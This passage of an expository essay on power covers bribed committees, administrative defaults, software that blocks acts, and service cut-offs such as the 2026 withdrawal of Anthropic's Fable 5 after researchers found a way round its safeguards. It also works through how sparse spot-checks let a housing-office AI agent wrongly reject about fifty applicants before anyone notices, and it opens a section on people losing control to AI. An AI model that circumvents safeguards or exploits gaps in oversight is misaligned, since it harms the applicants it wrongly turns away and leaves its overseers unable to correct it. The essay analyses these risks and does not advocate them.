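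An outsider can also exploit a committee's voting rule. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how a briber can get a committee to approve a proposal that every member opposes, while paying almost nothing.

Suppose five members vote by simple majority on a motion that would cost each of them 10. A developer promises each member 11 if he votes yes and his vote is decisive, and 0.01 if he votes yes and his vote is not decisive. A member's vote is decisive only if exactly two of the other four vote yes.

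| How many of the other four vote yes | Result for a member who votes no | Result for a member who votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the motion fails anyway) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 (his vote is decisive) | 0 | −10 + 11 = 1 |
| 3 or 4 (the motion passes anyway) | −10 | −9.99 |

Each member does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. All five vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive. The developer pays 0.05 in total, and the members lose 50 between them. The developer would gain even if the motion were worth only 1 to her. If a single official had decided for all five and stood to lose 10, as each member did, she would have had to pay him more than 10.

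The members cannot protect themselves by agreeing to vote no unless they can enforce the agreement, because each would still gain by breaking it. Nobody has threatened them. Each member is slightly better off accepting his offer, given what the others do, but together the offers leave all of them much worse off. An inducement can therefore harm the people who accept it when each controls only part of the result.

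The scheme works only if the developer can see how everyone voted and the members believe that she would pay 11 if she had to. The members must also care only about money and the outcome, since a member who would be ashamed to vote for a bad motion has a reason to refuse the 0.01. But even without such an elaborate contract, a vote is cheap when its owner thinks it will not matter. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* applies this idea to the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tried to bribe a jury. Testimony suggests that he wanted jurors to believe he had already bought the others.

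### Defaults, deadlines and paperwork

Procedures also give organisations power over people who never vote on anything. An office that handles applications decides how long people have to act, what they must prove, and what happens if they do nothing. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that an American company had started enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86 per cent, compared with 49 per cent among employees who had joined shortly before and had to sign up themselves. The company had changed only what happened to employees who did nothing, and both groups were free to choose.

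A default can also take away something people want to keep. In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to work or do similar activities for 80 hours a month. They had to report their hours every month, at first only through a website. Anyone who missed three months lost their insurance for the rest of the year. By the end of 2018 about 18,000 people had lost it.

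In a study published in 2019, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed people in Arkansas and three other states before and after the change. They found that more than 95 per cent of those the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. About a third had not heard of the requirement. In Arkansas, the share of people aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, but employment did not increase. By Dahl's measure, the state gained considerable power to remove people from the programme but hardly any to make them work.

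This kind of power is easy to overlook because an applicant who loses her insurance this way may blame herself for missing the deadline. It is also easy to use by accident. Arkansas officials may have wanted only to encourage work, but the people who missed the deadline still lost their insurance.

### Defences

Letting members make their own proposals removes much of a proposer's power. If an Oregon resident could have put a budget of 100 on the ballot, it would have beaten the budget of 160. In the town with the roads and schools, anyone with the right to amend could have proposed returning to the original compromise, and all three members would have voted for it. The students at Caltech could have chosen A if the full group had been able to revive an option that a subcommittee had dropped. For people whose concerns never reach the agenda, *Nondecision Making* recommends bringing more of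 them into the process and giving them the knowledge to take part, for example through community development corporations.

When majority preferences form a cycle, an open agenda lets a majority keep replacing A with C, C with B and B with A. Somebody has to end the debate, and whoever chooses when to do so can decide the result. Where cycles are likely, it may be safer to fix the order of votes before anyone knows the proposals.

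Changing the fallback can help too, as Oregon's safety net did. It also protects people from losing benefits over paperwork. If Arkansas had kept people insured until it had evidence that they did not qualify, nobody would have lost coverage just for missing a deadline.

The most direct defence against Dal Bó's developer is to require unanimity. Every yes vote is then decisive, so she has to pay each of the five members 11, or 55 in total. But unanimity also lets one stubborn member block proposals that the other four badly need. Dal Bó also considered letting members first vote on whether to require unanimity for the motion. The nearly free bribe then fails because members prefer to switch. If the switch itself requires everyone's consent, however, the developer can prevent it by paying one member about 10.

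A secret ballot stops the developer from paying for decisive votes, since she cannot tell who cast them. She can make payment depend only on whether the motion passes, and she has to promise three members slightly more than 10 each. But secrecy also prevents constituents from punishing only the representatives who sold their votes. The table applies Dal Bó's formulas to the five-member committee, on the assumption that constituents punish only those who voted yes in an open vote, and all five members if the motion passes in a secret one.

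| Cost to a member of his constituents' punishment | Price of the committee, open vote | Price of the committee, secret vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 |

Secret voting makes it more expensive to bribe members who have little to fear from constituents. When members have a lot to fear, bribes cost the same whether the vote is secret or open, but an open vote lets constituents remove the members who took the money and keep the rest. Dal Bó therefore favoured secret ballots in general elections, where voters are accountable to nobody, and open votes in legislatures, provided that constituents know enough to recognise a bad vote.

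## Control by design: removing options instead of punishing their use

When someone builds a rule into a system, the people it affects no longer decide whether to follow it. A clerk can accept a late form, and committee members can overrule a chair if enough of them object, but a website that stops taking forms at midnight leaves an applicant with nobody to persuade.

Gatwick airport closed for two days in December 2018 after someone saw an unauthorised drone nearby. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2019) describes two responses in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*. The British government promised the police new powers and widened the no-fly zone for drones around airports. Other people wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there. A pilot can break a no-fly rule and risk punishment, but if the drone's software stops it at the edge of the zone, the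 pilot cannot disobey.

### Lessig's four regulators

In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. A speed limit is a law, disapproval of racist jokes is a norm, and markets regulate through prices. Lessig used "architecture" to mean the physical world, including what people have built, such as a wall that stops a neighbour from looking in. On the internet, software and hardware regulate behaviour as architecture does, for example by requiring a password.

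Law and norms work largely by punishing people after they act, although people also come to accept norms as their own. Markets and architecture constrain people as they act. Lessig gives the example of a brick wall, which stops people from walking through it instead of punishing them afterwards.

Governments can use law to forbid behaviour directly or to change the norms, prices and product designs that influence it. To reduce smoking, a government can ban it, pay for advertisements against it, tax cigarettes, or make manufacturers cut the nicotine. Lessig imagined a similar law for the internet. Browser makers would have to add a children's mode that identified the user as a minor, and websites would have to block harmful material for anyone using it. At the time, two companies made about 90 per cent of browsers, so it would have been easy to notice if they had ignored the law.

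*Regulation by Software* (2005) objects that software differs from walls and roads because it applies rules, its workings can be hidden, users cannot ignore it, and it can fail suddenly. A wall usually cracks before it falls, but a fault in a program that checks passwords can lock out every customer at once.

### Technological management

Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for regulation that makes an unwanted act impossible instead of punishing it. It limits what people can do in practice, regardless of what the law permits. He describes a spectrum from soft to hard measures. A camera that identifies drone pilots is soft because it helps the police enforce a rule that pilots can still break, while software that keeps drones out of a restricted zone is hard.

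Suppose the fine for flying a drone near an airport is 1,000 and the police catch one pilot in ten, so a flight costs a pilot 100 on average. A hobbyist who values the flight at 50 stays away. A photographer who could sell the pictures for 500 flies anyway, and so does a volunteer searching for a missing child. A court can fine the photographer and excuse the volunteer. Software that blocks drones from flying near the airport stops all three, regardless of why they want to fly.

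Brownsword thinks hard measures are not norms, because they concern what people can do rather than what they ought to do. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, agree that a rule guides someone only if disobedience remains a practical option, but argue that a block shifts the rule to other people. A manufacturer legally required to install the software can still disobey and face punishment. The government has replaced a rule for many pilots with a rule for a few companies, which it can supervise more easily.

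Those companies then do work that several institutions normally share. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who writes that law in the form of code ends up "collapsing the distance between legislator, executive and court." An engineer who decides where the drone stops has interpreted the no-fly rule and applied it to every future flight before any pilot can argue about a particular flight.

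### Power from outside and power in between

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) distinguishes means of power from modalities of power. A means is the tool or practice someone uses, such as law, a parent's voice or an algorithm. A modality is the way they use it, such as coercing people, nudging them or pre-empting them (Lazar's term for settling in advance what they can do). In principle, any means can serve any modality. Legislators can use law to threaten smugglers with prison or to decide which couples can marry. An app's owner can use software to block a message or to fine its sender.

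Lazar also distinguishes extrinsic power, which sets limits from outside, from intermediary power. Intermediary power belongs to whoever runs the channel through which people deal with one another, and it partly constitutes their relationship. Lazar compares extrinsic power to a river's banks and intermediary power to the bonds between the water's molecules. Two neighbours haggling over a bicycle in the street are subject to the law of sale, but they deal with each other directly. If they can bargain only through an app, its owner decides whether they can make counter-offers or learn each other's names.

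Intermediaries are much older than computers. A matchmaker or broker can adapt to each client but can serve only a limited number. Languages and legal systems shape what millions of people can do together, but nobody can change a language at will, and lawmakers need time to publicise new laws. Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines, combine the reach of a social structure with the adaptability of an agent. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, could change what a vast number of people saw by altering Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising political posts. Lazar does not think such changes always have the effects their designers want.

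Renée Jørgensen's *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), a reply to the lecture behind Lazar's essay, argues that he exaggerates the contrast with law. Well into the 1880s, many married women in the United States could not own property in their own names. Nobody had to threaten them, because the law defined a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person. Power can also pre-empt people's actions from outside, as when a city puts armrests on park benches so that nobody can lie down.

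Jørgensen thinks that how completely an option can be removed depends more on the kind of option than on whether a computer is involved. Some options, such as getting married or scoring a touchdown, exist only because a social practice defines them, and whoever controls the practice can withhold them completely. Others, such as speaking, have so many uses that it is hard to block some uses and allow the rest. For example, in 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters got past online filters by repeatedly posting the characters for "good" and "yes".

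These examples undermine any simple contrast between law that people can disobey and software that they can't. They are a weaker objection to Lazar's point about adaptability, because a legislature that redefines marriage normally does so in public and for everyone, whereas the owner of an app can withdraw a function from a single user within minutes.

### Six operations on one platform

Suppose the beach-front owners buy the app that most of the town uses to arrange outings, sell second-hand goods and run clubs, and use it to keep people off the beach. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes most of the techniques they could use. The table shows how each might affect a resident who wants to organise a beach outing.

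| What the owners have the app do | Can she refuse? | Can she notice? | Earlier form of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block: it will not publish the outing | No, unless she uses another channel | Yes if it displays an error, but not if it shows the post only to her | Force, like the locked gate |
| Make harder: a beach outing needs six forms and any other outing needs one | Yes, by filling in the forms | She notices the forms, but may not know that other outings need fewer | Procedure, like the monthly reports in Arkansas |
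| Penalise automatically: three beach posts cost her the right to sell goods for a month | Yes, at the cost of her sales | Yes, if the owners want to deter her | Coercion through control of something she needs |
| Rank: the outing appears below 200 other items | No, though readers can scroll down | Probably not, since she may not see what others see | Agenda control and selective evidence |
| Recommend: it suggests the swimming pool on hot days | Yes, by ignoring it | She sees the suggestion but not the reason for it | Persuasion, or manipulation if the suggestion misleads her |
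| Create an option: it offers a free bus to another beach | Yes, and be no worse off | Yes | Inducement |

Ranking can have a large effect without taking anything away from readers. Suppose 1,000 residents open the app on a Saturday, and one in twenty of those who see the outing will go. If it is near the top of the list, all 1,000 see it and 50 go. If it is below 200 other items, perhaps 10 see it and most likely nobody goes. The outing then fails, even though the owners' power over each resident is only about 0.05 by Dahl's measure, since nearly all of them would have stayed at home anyway.

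The owners can also combine these techniques and adjust them to each resident's history. They might offer the bus to families, hide the outing from surfers and penalise only the organiser. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls the constant, personalised adjustment of people's choices "hypernudging".

*Algorithms and the justification of power*, Morgan MacInnes's summary of a seminar by Lazar, reports his reply to the objection that anyone who dislikes this kind of control can stop using the app. Lazar replies that most people can no longer reasonably do without such services, and that those who do must still live with their effects on society. The first point depends on the service, because the owners have little power over a resident who can reach the same people through another app.

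### Digital locks, avatars and refusals by AI models

A digital lock controls what people can do with a film, book or song after they have bought it. It may prevent all copying, even where copyright law would allow a teacher to copy a short extract for a class. People with the right software can break some of these locks, but American law has generally forbidden this since 1998. Publishers therefore rely on the lock to stop most buyers and on the threat of legal penalties to deter the few who could break it.

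In its Horizon virtual world, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each avatar, the figure that represents a user, to stop other users from groping it. Meta could instead have banned groping and suspended offenders, but then it would have acted only after a victim had gone through the experience. The boundary takes an option away from one user to protect another. A boundary that nobody could switch off would also keep apart friends who wanted to stand closer.

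AI companies use two main methods to stop people from getting certain material out of their models. Filters reject some requests before the model answers them, or stop an answer from reaching the user. Companies also train the models to refuse. In one method Lazar describes, one copy of a model writes pairs of answers to many requests, and another copy ranks them against written principles. The company uses the rankings to train another model to score answers, then adjusts the original until it reliably produces high-scoring answers. Lazar points out that this training, usually described as a way to control the model, also controls the user, such as someone who wants instructions for making a bomb.

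Asking a model for text is a general-purpose option in Jørgensen's sense, which makes it difficult to block only the harmful uses. A filter that rejects every question that mentions poison will frustrate a crime novelist and may miss a poisoner who avoids the word. Users can also notice a flat refusal more easily than an omission from an answer.

### Whether a block is coercion

None of these three blocks is coercion by Nozick's conditions, because none involves a threat. Someone who tries to copy a locked film and fails has not complied with anything either. The digital lock is force in Lucas's sense, like the locked gate, because without it he could have copied the film by himself.

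The avatar boundary is harder to classify, because every movement of an avatar depends on Meta's software. If Meta had never written the code for walking, it would be odd to say that it forced everyone to stand still, just as the rules of chess do not force rooks to stay off the diagonals. To call the boundary force, we need a baseline, as we do for threats and offers. A sensible baseline is what users could do if the system lacked this rule but was otherwise the same. Avatars could then stand as close together as their users liked, so the boundary is force. This baseline is less helpful for functions that nobody ever built, because there may be no single way the system would have worked with them.

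Someone who can block access can also threaten to do so, as when a company tells a user to accept new terms or lose her account. Whether that is coercion depends on the baseline, as it does with a threat of dismissal.

Showing that a block is not coercive does little to justify it. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose designers have made their rules impossible to break. Its inhabitants cannot hit or steal from each other, and software stops any message the designers disapprove of. The designers don't need to threaten anyone, and a duty to obey would be pointless because nobody can disobey. The inhabitants could still reasonably ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. Political philosophers have mostly asked what justifies coercion, and Lazar concludes that they should ask more broadly what gives anyone the right to govern.

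### Inferring intentions from designs

The beach-front owners bought the app to keep people away, but outsiders usually see only a design and have to guess its purpose. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, made them low to keep out twelve-foot buses. This would make it harder for poor and Black people, who mostly used public transport, to reach the public park at Jones Beach. Winner, who took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, added that Moses had vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

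In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges concluded that the story was untrue. He found that Caro had relied on two interviews. In one, an engineer who had worked for Moses recalled an instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. In the other, a planner described measuring a low bridge with his arm, which does not show why it was low. *The Washington Post*, quoted in the forum post *Do artifacts have politics*, gives Joerges's alternative explanation that commercial traffic was banned from the parkways anyway, higher bridges would have cost much more, and parks commissioners elsewhere built the same way. Joerges did not doubt Moses's prejudice, and called him a "structural racist".

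The engineer's memory is still some evidence for Caro's account. In a message that Berry (2015) reproduces, Thomas Haigh leaned towards the view that Caro was right at first and that buses later became lower. But the bridges themselves are weak evidence of Moses's motive. An observer might start by thinking there is an even chance that Moses wanted to keep bus passengers out. If Moses would certainly have built low bridges for that purpose, and without it would still have had a 90 per cent chance of building them for ordinary reasons, seeing them should raise the observer's estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent.

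A design is better evidence of a hidden purpose when it serves the official one badly. Winner describes how Cyrus McCormick II, who made harvesting machines in Chicago, fought a union of skilled metalworkers in the 1880s. He spent an estimated $500,000 on new moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. They produced worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then the union was gone. If a manager with ordinary motives would have bought such machines only one time in ten, the same calculation gives a 91 per cent probability that McCormick bought them to break the union. He may not have known how badly they would work, since they were largely untested. But he also said that he wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men", which is stronger evidence of his purpose than the machines are.

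Winner thought that a design could have political effects without a hostile purpose. Architects and engineers long made buildings and buses that many disabled people could not use, mostly out of neglect. The mechanical tomato harvester helped reduce the number of tomato growers in California from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner knew of nobody who thought its inventors had planned this. An architect who forgets a ramp excludes wheelchair users without imposing his will on them. If the building's owner hears their complaints and still refuses to add a ramp, the exclusion is partly the owner's choice.

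### Whether to block or to punish

The best argument for blocking an act is that it prevents harm instead of responding to it. The United States considered requiring cars that would not start unless people fastened their seat belts. According to Brownsword, the Department of Transportation estimated that this would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress rejected the idea in 1974, largely because members saw it as an intrusion into a private space. They also worried about what the government might build into cars next, a concern that went beyond a driver's freedom to go without a belt, which seems minor compared with so many lives.

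Blocks can also protect people from each other without police or prisons. A rich man can treat a fine as the price of flying his drone near an airport, but he cannot pay his way past software that stops the drone from flying there. Lazar thinks platforms have to govern how their users treat one another, because otherwise the strong will prey on the weak. A platform that lets anyone send a stranger a thousand messages has also chosen to give senders power over recipients.

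Lazar argues that law has two "accidental virtues", publicity and resistibility, which blocks don't need in order to work. Lawmakers have to publish a law if they want people to follow it, and publication also lets people criticise it. The beach-front owners would have to announce a penalty to deter anyone, but they could hide posts without telling anyone. People can also break a law they think unjust, and do so openly to win support. Jørgensen replies that any rule that depends on people's compliance has these virtues, and that some laws lack them, as the law on married women's property did. She also worries that people may tolerate censorship more readily when a system fails to deliver a message than when the police arrest its author.

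A block is easiest to defend when the act nearly always harms someone else and designers can define it precisely. The avatar boundary nearly meets both conditions, especially if friends can switch it off for each other. Digital locks are harder to defend because they also stop copying that the law permits. For AI models, how defensible a refusal is depends on the request. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a working bomb design, but many people have good reasons to ask about poisons.

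Designers can also let people override a block and answer for it afterwards. For example, a drone's software could let a pilot enter a restricted zone around an airport after giving his name and a reason, and immediately alert the airport. A volunteer looking for a missing child could then start searching and explain himself later. A photographer could also get in, so the airport would lose some protection, but he would have to pay a fine.

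## Who holds the power in a technical system

Several agents can hold power through the same technical system, and the person it stops often cannot tell which of them is responsible. A photographer whose drone stops at the edge of an airport may blame the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer installed the block only because the law required it.

On the beach-front owners' app, for example, the owners can hide a resident's post about an outing, and a government can order them to hide it. If the app automatically hides any post that gets twenty complaints, twenty neighbours can hide it too, even if the owners don't know the post exists.

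Operators sometimes have more power than governments over how a technical system works. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps to help them trace people who had been near an infected person. Lazar points out that such apps worked well on most phones only if they used a Bluetooth protocol designed by Apple and Google. The two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support the authorities' own contact tracers. Lazar thinks the choice belonged to the health authorities, though he does not say that the companies chose wrongly.

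### When the system itself has power

Lazar also proposes that a system very likely holds power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible.

A fixed rule fails this test. Suppose a bank's software disables a leased car whenever a payment is late. The software affects the driver but only applies the bank's rule, so the power is the bank's. Automation increases that power by making the penalty more certain. If losing the car would cost the driver 3,000, and debt collectors would have taken it in one case out of five, a missed payment would have cost him 600 on average. With the software, it costs him 3,000.

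A recommender, the program that selects what each user of a social network sees, is harder to classify. Managers choose a target, such as minutes spent on the site, and the program learns from past behaviour which posts keep each person on the site. Managers can change the target or switch the program off, but none of them decided to show a particular teenager forty videos about dieting. It is also unclear what "could do otherwise" means for a program that would have chosen other videos if its data had been different, since a thermostat also responds differently to a different temperature.

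Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. This is plausible for what a chatbot writes, because its operator cannot supervise each of its millions of conversations, but less plausible for whether the chatbot runs at all, because the operator can withdraw it within hours.

An AI agent that acts without waiting for approval can escape supervision for longer than one that must wait. Suppose a housing office lets an agent decide 500 applications a day, and staff check ten of them at random. If the agent wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred for the same bad reason, staff have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one of these rejections each day. On average, the agent will have wrongly rejected about fifty people before anyone notices. The office still has real control because it can stop using the agent, but it will not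 know to do so until after those people have been turned away.

Some philosophers object that only people can hold this kind of power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will or intentions. Weber's definition of power also refers to an agent's will. There is also a practical reason for the objection, since a housing office might avoid blame by shifting it to its agent.

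The office is responsible for an agent it put in charge, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite he did not choose, and this answers the practical worry. The point about will is convincing for the disabled car, but less so for an agent that pursues a goal and tries another route when something blocks it. Predicting what such an agent will do to applicants requires considering its goal as well as the office's instructions. Whether people could lose control of such agents altogether is a separate question.

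### Degree, scope and concentration

Lazar measures power in three ways. Its degree is how large and reliable its effects on a person are, its scope is how much of that person's life it covers, and its concentration depends on how many people one agent has power over. He illustrates concentration with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts, but the head of the company behind COMPAS can affect thousands of these decisions by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

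A little power over each person can add up to a lot of power over a group. Lazar imagines someone who can influence each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent. Suppose ten million voters each have an even chance of choosing either of two candidates, and a company can raise the chance that each votes for its favourite to 50.1 per cent. By Dahl's measure, the company's power over each voter is 0.001. The favourite gains 10,000 votes on average. If voters decide independently, luck will rarely change the total by more than 4,000, so the favourite goes from an even chance of winning to near certainty, and the company's power over the result is about 0.5.

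Real voters respond to the same news, which makes elections much less predictable than if each voter decided independently. If unforeseen events typically move a candidate's share by two percentage points, an extra tenth of a point raises the candidate's chance of winning only from 50 to about 52 per cent. The company's power over the result is then 0.02, which is still twenty times its power over any one voter.

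### Three cut-offs

Withdrawing a service can involve a state, an operator and several other companies. The table outlines three cases.

| Cut-off | Who decided | Who carried it out | What made it effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials of the International Criminal Court, from 2025 | The American government | American companies, foreign banks and perhaps the court's own staff | Penalties for companies that kept serving the officials |
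| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Elon Musk, possibly within limits set by American sanctions | SpaceX, by leaving coverage off | SpaceX's control of the satellites |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | The American government for foreigners, and Anthropic for everyone else | Anthropic | Penalties for breaking export law, and Anthropic's control of its servers |

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

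In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. According to IO+'s *How U.S. sanctions are luring Europe into a digital trap* (2026), the United States later sanctioned at least 12 judges and several other officials in response to the court's investigations of Israeli leaders. The sanctions bar the officials from the United States, freeze any assets they have there, and forbid Americans and American companies to provide them with services.

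The judge Beti Hohler told the European Parliament that Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal blocked or cancelled her accounts overnight, as ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele* reports. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who had approved an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, lost the use of his bank card because his French bank relied on Visa, an American company. In Lazar's terms, the sanctions had a wide scope because so many everyday activities depend on a few American companies.

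American police could not arrest a judge in The Hague, but the American government could fine or prosecute a company that kept serving her. Basu's landlord used the same method when he pressured a labourer by threatening the merchant. The judge stood to lose her bank card and her accounts. A defender of the view that all power rests on violence could say that officials would eventually jail an executive who defied the sanctions, but that threat was against the executive, not the judge.

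It remains unclear who disconnected Khan from his Microsoft email. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the account, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied this, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection" and had never suspended its services to the court, but its statement did not say who disconnected him. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, later told a British House of Commons committee that the court had made the decision, but Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company then asked for the record to be changed.

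Whether Microsoft or the court cut off Khan's account matters for judging Microsoft, but much less for judging the American government's power, because he would presumably have kept the account without the sanctions. Even if the court's own staff cut it off, they may have done so to protect everyone else's access.

The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the entire court. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters. The earlier sanctions had evidently not achieved everything the American government wanted.

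Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) reports that the new sanctions come with temporary exemptions, including one for email, web hosting and video calls. The lawyer Peter Harrell reads this as an attempt to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology. If he is right, using this power drives customers towards other suppliers, as it does with China's rare earths.

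### Starlink in Ukraine

After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that when Ukraine sent explosive sea drones to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea, Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast, so the drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

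Isaacson corrected this when the book came out. Coverage near Crimea had never been on, though Ukrainian officials thought it was. When they asked Musk to activate it for the attack, he refused. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later said that American sanctions prevented him from offering service in Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president to switch it on.

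The correction affects the moral judgment of Musk's decision more than it affects how much power he had. Many people would judge him less harshly for refusing to extend a connection than for cutting one off in the middle of an attack, because the refusal took away nothing the Ukrainians already had. But in both versions the drones needed the connection and Musk decided whether they got it. If his account of the sanctions is accurate, he shared that power with the American government, which could have permitted or ordered the service.

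Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered existing Starlink coverage shut down in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022, and that troops lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, one company's owner disrupted an army's advance without using a weapon, and the army could do little because it had no comparable service.

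### The withdrawal of two AI models

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, even in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American customers to whom the rule did not apply.

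The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

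The government's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that a company releases a model's technology to someone who only sends the model questions. But Anthropic obeyed within hours. A customer sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, so the order had its effect long before a court could be expected to rule on its legality.

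The government also gained concessions. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocks harmless requests more often. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, according to the commerce secretary, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Fable returned to the public on 1 July, but Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations.

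### Whether unused power matters

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, its competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a wider release about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. If OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, the government got its way without using its power again, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as keeping the government as a customer.

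The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination covers such cases. As Hamilton quotes him, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in some of the other's choices "with impunity and at will". A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any moment. Pettit thinks people can also interfere without dominating anyone, as when someone locks up the drink of an alcoholic who is grateful for it.

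Hamilton argues that social networks and online advertisers dominate their users. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because ring advertisements might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. This shows that people change their behaviour in anticipation, but it is a weak case of domination because the man can protect himself in a few seconds and because, for domination, Pettit requires a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. Hamilton's stronger argument is that executives of multinational platforms can influence elections in countries whose governments struggle to hold them to account.

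Critics of Pettit think that the possibility of interference is too weak a test. Lazar distinguishes it from the *risk* of interference, and he counts the risks someone faces when measuring how much power another has over them. He credits the view that freedom depends on this risk to the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. Kramer imagined a giant who is strong enough to rule his neighbours but wants only to live alone in the hills. If there is almost no chance that he will bother them, it is hard to see what freedom they have lost. Almost any email provider could close almost any account, so a test based on possibility treats an ordinary customer and an ICC judge alike, although the judge is much more likely to lose the account.

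Pettit's supporters reply that a slave can reduce the risk by flattering his master, but that this does not make him free. Carter answers by asking what would happen if the slave did something else. Suppose a judge has a 1 per cent chance of losing her accounts if she avoids cases that anger the American government, and a 60 per cent chance if she takes them. She can probably keep her accounts by avoiding these cases, but she cannot count on keeping them if she does her job. Measuring the risk attached to each choice reveals this loss of freedom, and also explains why the giant's neighbours have lost so little.

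Lazar argues that one-way power makes a relationship unequal however well the stronger party behaves. A measure of risk can miss this inequality. Users of a platform whose owner would never mistreat them may have little to fear, but they can still object that he alone makes the rules they must follow.

Legal limits can reduce the risk and the inequality while still letting a government act. The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials who want to suspend a widely used AI model should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

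Customers can also protect themselves by running a model on their own computers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned in June about America's ability to "turn off the switch" on AI that other economies depend on. It adds that companies can download the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere. A developer or foreign government then cannot cut off a customer's copy by closing an account, but it also cannot recall the copy if the model turns out to be dangerous.

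## Whether people could lose control to AI systems without force

When the American government had two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026, people gave the order, carried it out and later reversed it. Some researchers fear that people will lose this kind of control to AI systems. Most have imagined an attack in which machines seize power. But even if no machine hurts or threatens anyone, people might also lose control because firms, governments and other institutions gradually stop needing them.

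### Bales's three kinds of disempowerment

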